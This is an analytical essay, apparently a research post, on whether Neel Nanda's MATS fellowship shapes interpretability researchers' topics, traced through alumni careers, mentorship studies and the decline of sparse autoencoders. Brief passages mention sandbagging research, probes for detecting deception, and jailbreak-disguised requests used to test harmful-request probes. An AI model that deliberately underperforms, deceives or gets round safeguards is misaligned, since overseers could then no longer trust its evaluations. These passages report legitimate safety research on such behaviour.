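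Counting people also overstates a short fellowship's importance as a source of research. Eight fellows working for 12 weeks do 96 weeks of research, a little under two years' worth. If Nanda taught eight fellows in each of three cohorts a year, he would supervise about five and a half years of work annually, as much as a professor with five or six doctoral students. Six-month extensions for every fellow would perhaps triple that total, but a handful of university groups could still match it.

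Such a group takes on perhaps one new student a year, while Nanda takes eight at a time. He therefore introduces far more people to the field than a typical professor, though he supervises each much more briefly. Universities can keep other lines of research going this way without teaching many of the newcomers who arrive through fellowships.

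## Whether mentees keep their mentors' topics

Nanda has less influence on the field if his fellows soon move on to other subjects. A fellowship lasts a few months and a research career can last 40 years, so they have plenty of time to drop their mentor's topic. Nobody has yet compared his alumni's research topics with those of similar people who never worked with him. The evidence consists of a few careers, surveys of MATS alumni, and some very large studies of mentors in older sciences.

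### Where Nanda's alumni went

In August 2025, Nanda told applicants that of the about 50 people he had mentored, seven were doing interpretability research at frontier labs and two others were leading teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Nine in 50 is a good record in a field with few permanent jobs. But he was advertising his stream, so he had good reason to mention the successes, and he gave no similar count for the other 40 or so.

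Arthur Conmy has the best-documented career of the seven. He already had several interpretability papers when he became a fellow, and his early work on finding circuits automatically was influential. He went on to lead applied interpretability under Nanda at Google DeepMind, where, according to MATS, he was one of the engineers who first added probes to deployed Gemini models. MATS now lists him at Anthropic, so his MATS stream and Nanda's belong to different labs.

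Conmy moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, but the description of his stream stayed the same word for word. He offers projects on reasoning models, on strange behaviour in ordinary models, and on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw. All of these would fit in Nanda's stream. Conmy's biography changed slightly. The Google DeepMind version described his circuit-finding as past work, while the Anthropic version lists circuits and sparse autoencoders among his current interests. Unless someone reused an old text, he has kept some interests that Nanda has largely dropped.

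Conmy may have influenced Nanda's choice of topics as much as Nanda influenced his. He was an experienced researcher when they met, and he worked on Nanda's team while it was changing direction. But Conmy's own fellows, who may include people from Nanda's sprint, probably get much of their direction from him, since he says he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast.

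Josh Engels also had several papers before he became a fellow. He now supervises newcomers together with Nanda, including on a 2026 project about how models acquire undesirable traits. Because they still work together, his choice of topics can't show whether Nanda's influence would last after they stopped. The same is true of Bilal Chughtai, who reverse-engineered small networks with Nanda in 2022. Chughtai and Engels were two of the three main contributors to a June 2026 paper with Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and Nanda and Conmy were among the co-authors.

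Joseph Bloom, who wrote SAE Lens, is a better test case because he works somewhere else. He was a fellow in the winter of 2023–24, when Nanda still preferred SAE projects, and he has supervised a paper on one of the weaknesses of SAEs. MATS now describes him as Head of Model Transparency at the AI Security Institute. He studies interpretability, the risk of losing control of AI, and how well people can monitor AI. His team recently published research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

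Bloom learned about SAEs as a fellow and worked mostly on them, but he has since moved towards safety problems, as Nanda did. Nanda's later writing may have influenced him, but Bloom's employer, an institute that tests models for the government, would want this research whatever Nanda thought.

Marius Hobbhahn's career shows how an alumnus of another stream can add to the field's variety. He wrote about interpretability as a fellow under Evan Hubinger and, according to MATS, now heads Apollo Research. A fellow who starts an organisation can hire people whose ideas differ from the mentor's, and may become an alternative to that mentor.

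Jobs at frontier labs are also less common than Nanda's list might suggest. MATS followed up fellows from all its streams about five months after the extension that ended in July 2024, and 18 replied. Six were doing independent research, four were doing PhDs and three had no job. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and did. One person joined a lab in a technical job outside safety. The PhD students have new supervisors, who may want different work from them. The independent researchers can choose their own topics as long as someone funds them.

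### What alumni say they learned

MATS also surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and published the results in 2024. Seventy-two people replied, 46% of those eligible. Of those who replied, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. The most helpful mentors had more experience and more time for their fellows, and several of them worked at frontier labs.

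One alumnus wrote that the best part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". The alumnus meant this as praise, but it is what critics of concentrated mentorship worry about. The alumnus added that these world-models came mostly from mentors but could also come from other experienced people. Another respondent picked up knowledge of the field from seminars, peers and conversations at parties, and found it hard to credit anyone in particular. Fellows may therefore come to think alike partly because they spend a summer together, whoever their mentors are.

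Some replies suggest the programme changed what people worked on. One alumnus would otherwise probably have spent time on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason. Another would probably not have gone into technical research at all, and wasn't sure the change was for the better. Many of those who planned to stay in research were interested in mechanistic interpretability. One of them hoped to work out how to decompose networks into parts so that the field could "get started properly".

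More than half of the eligible alumni didn't answer the survey, and those who had left the field or regretted the fellowship had less reason to respond. MATS collected most of the answers in early to mid-2024, about when Nanda was changing his mind, so the survey can't show whether his alumni did too.

In a later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them, and 123 responded. They mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a reference from their mentor 21 times. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to take part. Alumni could benefit in all these ways without working on their mentors' topics again. But a mentor's reference can help them get a job, and their employer may then decide what they study for years.

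### Staying close and moving away in older sciences

Studies of scientific careers have much larger samples. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. Because the best mentors attract the best students, they grouped mentors with similar records on 11 measures, such as citations and number of students. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. Protégés of these future prizewinners were 2.1 times as likely to win prizes as protégés of the other mentors, and they were more likely to pioneer their own topics.

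The researchers also measured how much each protégé's topics differed from the mentor's. An increase of 0.1 on this measure was associated with about 20% higher odds of winning a prize. The paper's text reports that protégés who wrote all their papers with their mentors had nearly 80% lower odds of winning than those who wrote none with them, and its regression table implies an even bigger gap.

Ma and colleagues think that good mentors pass on tacit knowledge, or skills that are hard to write down, such as selecting a problem or framing a question. Protégés can then use these skills on other topics. This knowledge is very close to what Nanda calls research taste. If Ma and colleagues are right, a mentor can have a lasting influence on people whose topics have nothing in common with his, and the field may not narrow at all. But the study compares protégés who moved away with those who stayed,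 and an association between moving away and winning prizes doesn't show that moving away causes success, because a scientist who is already doing well has more freedom to pick a new subject.

The timing of such moves matters more for interpretability. Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, examined over 500,000 mentor-mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They grouped papers into topics according to which ones later authors cite together. They classified a mentor's topics as primary if the mentor published on them relatively often and secondary otherwise, and classified topics that only the mentee worked on as new.

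In their first ten years, mentees earned roughly equal numbers of citations for work on their mentors' primary and secondary topics, and the fewest for work on new topics. On average, new topics overtook the mentors' primary topics in citations only after about 20 years. Nanda's earliest mentees started in 2022. If interpretability resembled chemistry or physics, most of them would still get much of their recognition for work close to his, and we could infer little from that about where they will end up. Topics in AI probably change faster, but four years is still a short time to judge whether an influence lasts.

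Xing and colleagues also qualify the advice to break away. Mentees earned the most citations over their careers when their topics were neither very close to their mentors' nor very far from them. The result held when the researchers measured distance by the meaning of the papers' texts instead of by citations. Mentees often did best in subjects that interested their mentors less. In chemistry, about 37% of mentees earned more citations than their mentors in the mentors' secondary topics but fewer in the primary ones, and only 1% did the reverse. Reverse-engineering might be such a secondary topic for a fellow of Nanda's today. Nanda still supervises a little of it and knows it well, but he is no longer among the people pushing it hardest.

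A trainee with two mentors can also combine their ideas. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 life scientists who had both a graduate and a postdoctoral mentor. It compared the language of trainees' and mentors' abstracts, leaving out papers coauthored by the people being compared. Trainees counted as successful if they later trained someone, which usually requires a stable research post.

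Trainees did better when their two mentors worked on dissimilar subjects and their own work stayed close to both. But the difference between the mentors was a fairly minor factor. The number of people the postdoctoral mentor trained per decade contributed nearly five times as much to the statistical model's accuracy, and each additional trainee per decade raised the odds of success by 8.9%.

These results may be compatible with Ma and colleagues' finding that protégés do better when they move away from their mentors' topics. Ma and colleagues measured success by prizes, which usually come late in a career, while Liénard and colleagues asked who gets a research post at all. Young scientists may well need to stay fairly close to a mentor's topics until they have a job, and then gain from leaving them. That pattern would also fit the slow separation that Xing and colleagues found.

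### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Mentors also affect who else enters their subject. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. It compared 3,076 small subfields in which they had worked with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

After a star scientist died, papers by the star's collaborators fell by 20.7%, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years, the increase had made up for the loss. The number of non-collaborators' papers among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%. Most of the new contributors came from other fields. They worked on the subfield's central problems but drew on ideas from outside it.

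Few of these stars had formal power over funding or journals, and fewer than 1% sat on a grant panel of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a star is enough to deter outsiders. A star's close collaborators seemed able to keep newcomers out even after the star died, especially in tight-knit subfields.

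This is the strongest evidence that one admired person can limit which ideas enter a field. Because it compares subfields where such a person died with similar subfields, it is also better evidence of cause and effect than the studies of mentees. It supports Hendrycks's worry about deference more than it supports any claim about what former students study.

When a leading scientist dies, their subject loses its most prominent defender. Ambitious interpretability lost a defender when Nanda moved to pragmatic interpretability, but it also gained a prominent critic because he explained his reasons in public, so it probably won't attract the same wave of outsiders. Newcomers with very different ideas could stay away from pragmatic interpretability, where he is now a leading figure. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences with a different structure. Medical research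 consists of many small, fairly independent subfields, whereas a few well-funded teams dominate much of interpretability.

### From years of training to twelve weeks

Most of these studies are about training that lasts for years, so their effect sizes don't necessarily apply to a 12-week fellowship. The studies also concentrate on people who stayed in research. Xing and colleagues included only scientists with at least 20 papers, and their main regressions covered careers of 30 years or more. Many fellows join companies, where an employer chooses their topics and citations matter less.

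The distinction between keeping a mentor's skills and keeping his topics probably does carry over. Bloom's career fits it, since he still does interpretability but has largely moved on from what he worked on as a fellow. However, tacit knowledge normally takes a lot of personal contact to learn, so an ordinary fellow may pick up only a little in 12 weeks. Engels and Conmy worked with Nanda for much longer, so they are poor guides to what happens to ordinary fellows.

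The results on having two mentors also seem relevant to fellows who have a doctoral supervisor as well as Nanda. Like Liénard's trainees, they may be able to combine the two mentors' ideas. A fellowship also resembles a postdoc in that it often comes just before a search for a permanent job. In Liénard's study, trainees' later success was more closely linked to their postdoctoral mentors than to their graduate mentors, although a postdoc typically lasted several years.

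### Comparing fellows with people who just missed a place

Comparing the weakest applicant Nanda accepts into his research phase with the strongest one he turns down would test his influence directly. About 32 people compete for the eight places, and these two are probably very similar researchers, but only the accepted one gets 12 weeks of his supervision.

MATS's data suggest that luck plays a large part in selection. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, which analysed applications to the whole programme, found that the information in an application explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows, depending on the cohort. A two-week sprint is presumably a better test than a written application, but it is unlikely to separate the eighth-best person from the ninth reliably.

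A study could work as follows:

1. Nanda or MATS provides the rankings from several past rounds, and the researchers take the four people just above the line and the four just below it in each.
2. They record what each person worked on in the sprint, to check that the two groups had similar interests beforehand.
3. Two years later, they collect everyone's papers, posts and job descriptions. They leave out anything written with Nanda and anything that merely finishes a fellowship project.
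4. Readers who don't know who got a place judge how closely each person's work matches the priorities Nanda had published at the time of the fellowship.
5. The researchers compare the two groups, keeping everyone in the group that the first decision put them in.

The last step is necessary because Nanda lets people reapply for the next cohort, so someone who just misses a place in one round could be his fellow a few months later. Counting her as a fellow would make the accepted group look more persistent and more committed to his subject than it was at first.

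The main problem is the small number of people. Five rounds would provide 20 people on each side. If half of the near misses were later working on Nanda's topics, a study of this size would reliably detect a difference only if about 90% of the fellows were doing so. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70%, which would still be a large effect, would require about 90 people on each side. That would take 23 rounds, or nearly eight years at three a year. People also do the sprint in pairs, so partners may succeed or fail together, and the sample contains less independent information than its size suggests.

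The near misses were also exposed to Nanda's influence. They have read his instructions, spent five weeks in his programme and competed for his approval. Nanda also helps some of them publish their sprint projects, and others go on to different MATS mentors. All of this would make the two groups more alike. If both groups later worked on the same topics, Nanda might have had no lasting influence on either, or a strong influence on both.

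A clear difference would be easier to interpret, because it would mean that a place in the research phase, with its supervision, paper and recommendation, changed what people went on to study. It wouldn't show which of these mattered most, and it wouldn't apply to the strongest fellows, who were never close to missing a place and may be more independent. The researchers would also have to report how many people left interpretability altogether, because if those who narrowly missed a place left more often, the ones who remained would be unusually determined.

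A similar comparison at the start of the process, between applicants who just got into the exploration phase and those who just missed it, would partly solve the problem of contact. Most of those rejected never work with Nanda, and each round has far more applicants near this cutoff. The rejected applicants have still read his advice and tried a problem they hoped he would like, but they are probably the closest anyone can get to a group of would-be interpretability researchers he didn't teach.

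The older rounds are especially useful because Nanda changed his mind in mid-2024. His ten fellows from the winter of 2023–24 trained while he was still encouraging work on SAEs. If the topics he taught them lasted, they should now be doing more work on SAEs and circuits than the people who just missed a place. If they are doing more pragmatic work than that group, they have probably kept following him. If both groups have moved equally far towards pragmatic work, the research phase probably didn't cause the shift.

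## Whether mentors or shared evidence moved the field

Suppose that Nanda's fellows and the people who just missed a place all lost interest in sparse autoencoders at about the same time. He may have persuaded them in meetings, in his instructions to applicants or through former fellows, which would be transmission. Or they may all have read the same disappointing results, a common cause that requires no persuasion. It is healthy for researchers to converge on similar work in response to good evidence, but if they are following a respected mentor, they will also follow him when he is wrong.

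SAEs are the best available test case because researchers adopted them and then lost much of their confidence in them within about 18 months, publishing numbers along the way.

### The rush into SAEs

In October 2023, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used SAEs to split a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 components. Many of these responded to something recognisable, such as DNA sequences or legal text. Hoagy Cunningham, Lee Sharkey and three colleagues had reported similar results a month earlier. Someone from the 2023 MATS programme later recalled, in an online discussion with Marks, the Anthropic mentor, that Cunningham had worked on the method there. So two groups, neither led by Nanda, reached much the same idea at about the same time.

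Several labs then tried to improve the method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists eight designs from the first 15 months.

| Design | Published | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4 October 2023 | Anthropic |
| Updated ReLU | 26 April 2024 | Anthropic |
| Gated | 1 May 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| TopK | 6 June 2024 | OpenAI |
| JumpReLU | 19 July 2024 | Google DeepMind |
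| BatchTopK | 19 July 2024 | Bussmann, Leask and Nanda |
| p-annealing | 31 July 2024 | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Matryoshka | 19 December 2024 | Bussmann, Leask and Nanda |

Many of the designs differ in how they select which components to switch on. TopK keeps a fixed number for every input, BatchTopK divides a total across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each component. Most of the developers wanted to reproduce a model's activations more accurately with fewer active components.

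Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all published new designs within six weeks in the spring of 2024. These teams were competing on the same problem and didn't need a shared mentor to find it interesting. But four of the eight designs came from Nanda's team or from Nanda and his fellow Bart Bussmann, so anyone who joined his stream that year was close to much of this work.

Google DeepMind (2024) also made SAEs easier for outsiders to study. On 31 July it released Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of free SAEs for two of its open models, and said it hoped to enable "more ambitious interpretability research". Nanda has said he was becoming more pessimistic about ambitious work around that time.

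*Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (Tan, 2024) describes the rush from a newcomer's side. Daniel Tan heard about sparse feature circuits, a method Marks and others developed for linking SAE components into an account of how a model does a task. It convinced him that researchers would finally understand language models from end to end, and he "committed fully to the nascent SAE bandwagon". At a hackathon, he built a tool for displaying these circuits, and he later tried to extend the method during the training phase of Nanda's stream. He was therefore convinced by other researchers' published work before Nanda taught him anything.

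### 113 tasks and five simple rivals

Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, both at MIT, carried out the most thorough early test as a project in Nanda's stream. They asked whether SAEs help people build probes. If an SAE's components match the concepts a model uses, a probe that uses a few of them should perform better when data is poor than one that uses thousands of raw activations.

They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a newspaper had printed a headline on its front page. For each task, they ran the texts through Google's Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activations at one layer. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 components whose activity differed most between the two answers. They compared these probes with five standard methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, that worked directly on the activations.

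If someone tries many SAEs and reports whichever does best on the final test, luck alone can make SAEs look good. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method for each task by its score on a validation set, and only then tested it on fresh data. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes lowered the average score slightly.

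The researchers had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average results in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, they often did worse than logistic regression. One component recognised the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it didn't respond to the French phrase.

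Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use a whole text instead of only its last token. Kantamneni and Engels also saw a gain, but it shrank when the rival methods used the whole text too. Their SAE probes beat the rival methods on 2.2% of tasks when all the methods used only the last token, and on 19.6% when only the SAE probes used the whole text. That share fell to 8.7% once the rival methods had a good way to use the whole text.

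The newer designs didn't clearly help either. The researchers found no statistically significant improvement in probing across the eight in the table. After more than a year of work, SAEs reproduced activations better but showed little improvement on these tasks.

SAEs did help the researchers find mistakes in their data. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one component's output repeatedly conflicted with the labels. Kantamneni and Engels had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the vote contradicted 25% of the labels. On the sentences with wrong labels, the component was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. An ordinary probe could also reveal the errors, but in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two researchers say that finding such problems was much easier with SAEs because websites with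 searchable descriptions of the components already existed.

One reader objected that even a perfect SAE might do worse than an ordinary probe in this comparison. A model may not represent "appeared on the front page" as a single concept, or may not do so at the layer the researchers chose. An ordinary probe can make up for that by combining hundreds of weak clues, but a probe limited to 16 components can't. The objection is a good one, because the experiment measures whether SAEs are useful for probing, and an SAE could fail at that while still finding concepts the model uses.

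### Google DeepMind's test and its decision

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind was running a similar test on a task closer to safety, recognising harmful requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying. They also made some harmful-looking requests innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

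A simple linear probe on the activations scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. A probe that used one SAE component couldn't fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 components could fit it, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar examples, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

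The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' approximate copies of the activations. These probes lost less than 0.001 on the training data but almost 0.05 on the unfamiliar examples. The SAEs apparently discarded information that probes need in new situations.

SAEs were good for checking data here too. One of the components that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The team then noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions and corrected this before training the final probes. That correction probably helped the linear probe as well, so the comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs.

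Smith and colleagues called their probing results disheartening, but not enough by themselves to justify changing course. They also cited other groups' negative results on probing, steering models and making models forget dangerous knowledge. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods. The team gave basic SAE research a lower priority and shifted to studying reasoning models, models with deliberately trained flaws, and how models differ before and after training. It speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but it kept them as a tool and encouraged people with promising ideas for fixing particular flaws in them to pursue those ideas.

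Marks thought the team was wrong to blame SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE split a model's activations completely into human concepts, a probe restricted to a few of those concepts might not generalise better. He also thought that when a method that requires no understanding of the model beats an SAE, researchers should usually lose some confidence in interpretability as a whole. Nanda replied that he had never relied on this experiment alone. He said that several practical tests had failed, SAEs had turned out to have many flaws, and most of the successes seemed contrived or involved only discovering things.

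### SAEs in 2026

People kept using SAEs after Google DeepMind lost interest in improving them. Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* on 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after the team announced its pragmatic approach. It includes SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a computation inside the network instead of copying its activations. The SAEs use a version of Bussmann and Nanda's Matryoshka method.

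McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe the release in the technical paper as a response to "a surge of recent work using SAEs". In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team recommends the SAEs for finding components connected to a behaviour and the transcoders for tracing circuits, and repeats that basic SAE research is no longer a priority. The announcement adds that ARENA, a course in technical AI safety, will switch its teaching material to the new models. Newcomers will therefore keep learning about SAEs from tools that Nanda's team built.

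The technical results since then have been mixed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, used artificial data with known components. Three of four leading SAE designs found only 7–9% of the components, even though those designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Developers who judged SAEs by how well they reproduced activations could therefore have scored well while missing nearly all the components they were looking for.

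Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks and in the methods that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were compared with. One study tried to make a model answer in a chosen language. Steering with a simple difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the same approach using SAE components scored 42.3. The two versions worked at different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap. Another study used an SAE to remove information about language so that a search could match documents by meaning across languages.

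In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs may be worse than other methods when researchers already know which concept they want, but are especially powerful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. This distinction offers a way to reconcile the results. It fits both sets of probing experiments, where SAEs performed worse on the chosen tasks but exposed unexpected problems in the data. Researchers are also still inventing new versions, such as *ClasSAE* (2026), from October.

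### Evidence that reached everyone

Others had asked for practical tests before Nanda's team did. In its December 2025 post, the Google DeepMind team thanked nine people by name for making its points earlier and influencing its thinking. They include Marks and Lindsey at Anthropic, Stanford professor Chris Potts, and outside critics such as Stephen Casper and Buck Shlegeris. The team also thanked Rohin Shah "for being right about many of these points well before we were". If the demand for practical tests spread from person to person, Nanda was among the people who got it from others.

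Several negative results came from people outside Nanda's group. Chaudhary and Geiger reported in 2024 that plain neurons were better than SAE components at separating a model's facts about geography. Wu and colleagues found that SAEs did poorly at steering. Apollo Research found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. These results could have led a researcher who didn't know of Nanda to drop SAEs.

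People who say that others changed course independently often have evidence like Tan's essay in mind. He published it on 30 December 2024, about three months before Google DeepMind's decision on SAEs and 11 months before it announced its pragmatic approach. He gave reasons from his own experience. His extension of sparse feature circuits had produced little, and he found nothing very interesting when he looked for the circuits that make a small Gemma model refuse requests. He also felt out of step with a field that was growing more optimistic.

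Tan's essay isn't fully independent evidence, since he had been through Nanda's training phase and Nanda's own doubts went back to mid-2024. But one reader of the essay hoped for a reply from Nanda and Joseph Bloom as people "who are more bullish on mech interp". If outsiders still saw Nanda as an optimist, his doubts can't have had much influence through his public writing. Tan was also about to start a fellowship with another MATS mentor, Owain Evans, and wanted to move towards work that was largely Evans's. Evans, rather than Nanda, may well have influenced where Tan went next.

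### Evidence that came through Nanda

The strongest reason to doubt that shared evidence alone moved the field is that Nanda helped produce much of that evidence. He was the main senior author on Kantamneni and Engels's paper, and Rajamanoharan, who co-led Google DeepMind's test, advised on it. Arthur Conmy, another member of the team, co-wrote the study on making models forget dangerous knowledge. Of the three outside results that Smith and colleagues cited on probing, forgetting and steering, only the steering result came from people with no such connection.

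The same people had worked on improving SAEs. Of Nanda's nine SAE papers from 2024 and 2025 on ML Anthology's list, three introduce better designs, judging by their titles, and four evaluate SAEs or question their results. Bussmann led two of the three improvements and also co-wrote *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

As their mentor, Nanda influenced how Kantamneni and Engels reached their negative results on SAEs, but he doesn't seem to have told them what to conclude. They wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and that the results discouraged them. They had believed that only SAEs could expose misleading patterns in their datasets. Nanda suggested running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text to see which tokens it responded to most. The probe found the patterns too, which greatly weakened one of the best arguments for SAEs.

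Here, Nanda passed on a habit of looking for strong rival methods, which led his fellows to change their minds. The code is public, so other researchers can repeat the comparison, and the main results also held for a Llama model with SAEs from a different group. The results aren't less true because a mentor suggested the experiment, but Nanda did affect which experiments people ran. If he had cared most about discovering unknown concepts, his fellows might have designed tests that SAEs were more likely to pass, and the published evidence in early 2025 would have looked better for SAEs.

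He also influenced senior people. Marks disagreed with him about the probing tests but gave him some of the credit for interpretability researchers' growing interest in practical applications. Hendrycks and Hiscott used the March 2025 decision as evidence two months later, opening their case against mechanistic interpretability with it. Someone who drops SAEs after reading that a leading team has done so is responding to public evidence, but that evidence is mostly another group's judgement.

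The timing is some further evidence that doubts about SAEs passed from mentors to mentees. When Kantamneni and Engels wrote their paper in early 2025, they knew of only two earlier papers reporting that SAEs failed on practical tasks. Nanda's doubts predated most of the published results, so people who worked with him could have heard his reasons months before anyone else read them.

Shared evidence probably explains most of the loss of confidence in SAEs, because the results were clear and some came from unconnected groups. It explains much less about what people did afterwards. Anthropic had seen the same weaknesses, yet in 2025 it was still building circuit-tracing tools from methods related to SAEs, while Google DeepMind moved on to other subjects. Arb Research's estimate that 50 to 100 people were still working on sparse coding at the end of 2025 suggests that many researchers read the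 results differently or didn't think they applied to their own plans.

### The missing count

Paper counts could separate the two explanations, but the published counts don't divide interpretability by method. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that the Scopus database had three publications under "mechanistic interpretability" for 2022, nine for 2023 and 23 for 2024. These totals don't show how many were about SAEs.

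A useful count would cover papers and substantial forum posts from October 2023 to the end of 2026, sorted by whether they improve SAEs, test them, use them for something else or don't involve them. Work on improving SAEs matters most, because that is what Google DeepMind gave up. A combined count of all SAE papers could keep rising even if hardly anyone was still trying to improve the method.

Each paper would also need a measure of its authors' distance from Nanda. His current fellows and team members would be closest, followed by former fellows, then people who had written papers with any of them, and finally everyone else. Papers that Nanda co-wrote should be left out, since they would show only that he had changed his own mind. The two explanations then predict different patterns:

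| Comparison | If shared evidence mattered most | If mentors mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| After the test results of February and March 2025 | Close and distant authors turn away from improving SAEs at similar rates | Close authors turn away first, and distant ones follow later or not at all |
| After the announcement of December 2025 | Little further change | A second fall, largest among people near Nanda |
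| Fellows of other interpretability mentors | Much the same pattern as Nanda's fellows | Each group follows its own mentor |

The first comparison is the least reliable because people near Nanda hear about results before publication, so they might change direction first even if they care only about the evidence. The December 2025 announcement is a better test because it contained many arguments but few new measurements of SAEs. If distant researchers dropped SAEs soon afterwards, they were probably responding to the team's judgement.

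Suppose that at the end of 2024, 20% of interpretability papers in both the closest and the most distant group were about improving SAEs. If that share fell to 8% in both groups by autumn 2025, that would favour shared evidence. If it fell to 5% in the closest group but stayed at 18% in the most distant until December and then dropped, that would favour transmission.

Papers have to be dated by their first public version. Kantamneni and Engels's paper appeared online in February 2025, and Google DeepMind had acted on it before it appeared at a conference that summer. The count should also use each method's share of papers instead of its total. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* counts 14,399 accepted papers at five large AI conferences in 2024 and 19,800 in 2025, so a method with the same number of papers in both years would have lost about a quarter of its share.

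Much of the groundwork exists. Lamsiyah and colleagues have published a register of their 138 studies, sorted partly by what researchers did with the SAE components, and author lists are public. The hardest part would be identifying fellows, especially those who left after the training phase. It would also help to record which sources authors cite when they explain why they no longer work on SAEs, since an author who cites the probing scores has a different reason from one who cites only Google DeepMind's decision.

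## When a less varied field does worse

Even if such a count showed newcomers following Nanda away from SAEs, the shift might not have hurt interpretability. When researchers all choose the most promising approach, they may be doing what the field needs, or they may be leaving a good alternative untried. Philosophers and economists have studied this problem with simple mathematical models. The models can't settle which is true of interpretability, but they show what the answer depends on.

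### Reasonable people on the same approach

Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) begins with the fall of the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things give off a special substance. By 1804, chemists had abandoned it for Lavoisier's new chemistry. Kitcher imagines that an experiment in 1787 lowered the probability of the old theory from 0.51 to 0.49. If all chemists worked on whichever theory was more probable, they would all have switched to the new one as soon as they heard the result. Each would have behaved reasonably, but anyone directing the community would have wanted some of them to keep working on the old theory while the evidence was so evenly balanced.

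Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could be large enough to move the continents. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea. Kitcher thinks geology benefited from their work, even if du Toit's choice was irrational for him personally.

Kitcher illustrates the problem with chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They can use X-rays or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays have the better odds, so everyone uses them, but only model-building could have revealed this molecule's structure. In his simplest version, each extra person raises a method's chance of success by less than the one before, up to a ceiling that depends on how good the method is. At some point, another person would therefore raise the worse method's chance by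 more than the better one's. Google DeepMind's argument about the marginal researcher follows the same logic, and by that logic people would eventually return to ambitious work.

### An invented example

Suppose that a field has 100 people and two approaches, which succeed or fail independently, and that it needs only one of them to succeed. With n people, the pragmatic approach succeeds with probability 0.5(1 − e^(−n/30)), and the ambitious one with probability 0.2(1 − e^(−n/30)). All of these numbers are made up. However many people work on them, the pragmatic approach never has more than a 50% chance of success, and the ambitious one never more than 20%. Thirty people give an approach about 63% of its maximum chance, and 70 give it about 90%.

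With 70 people on pragmatic work and 30 on ambitious work, the chances of success are about 0.45 and 0.13. Both fail with probability 0.55 × 0.87, or 0.48, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.52.

| Pragmatic researchers | Ambitious researchers | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 83 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 70 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 70 | 30 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.48 |

The best split is 71 pragmatic researchers to 29 others. A field that starts with 30 pragmatic researchers gains a lot when 40 more switch to pragmatic work, but loses nearly half of that gain if everyone else switches too.

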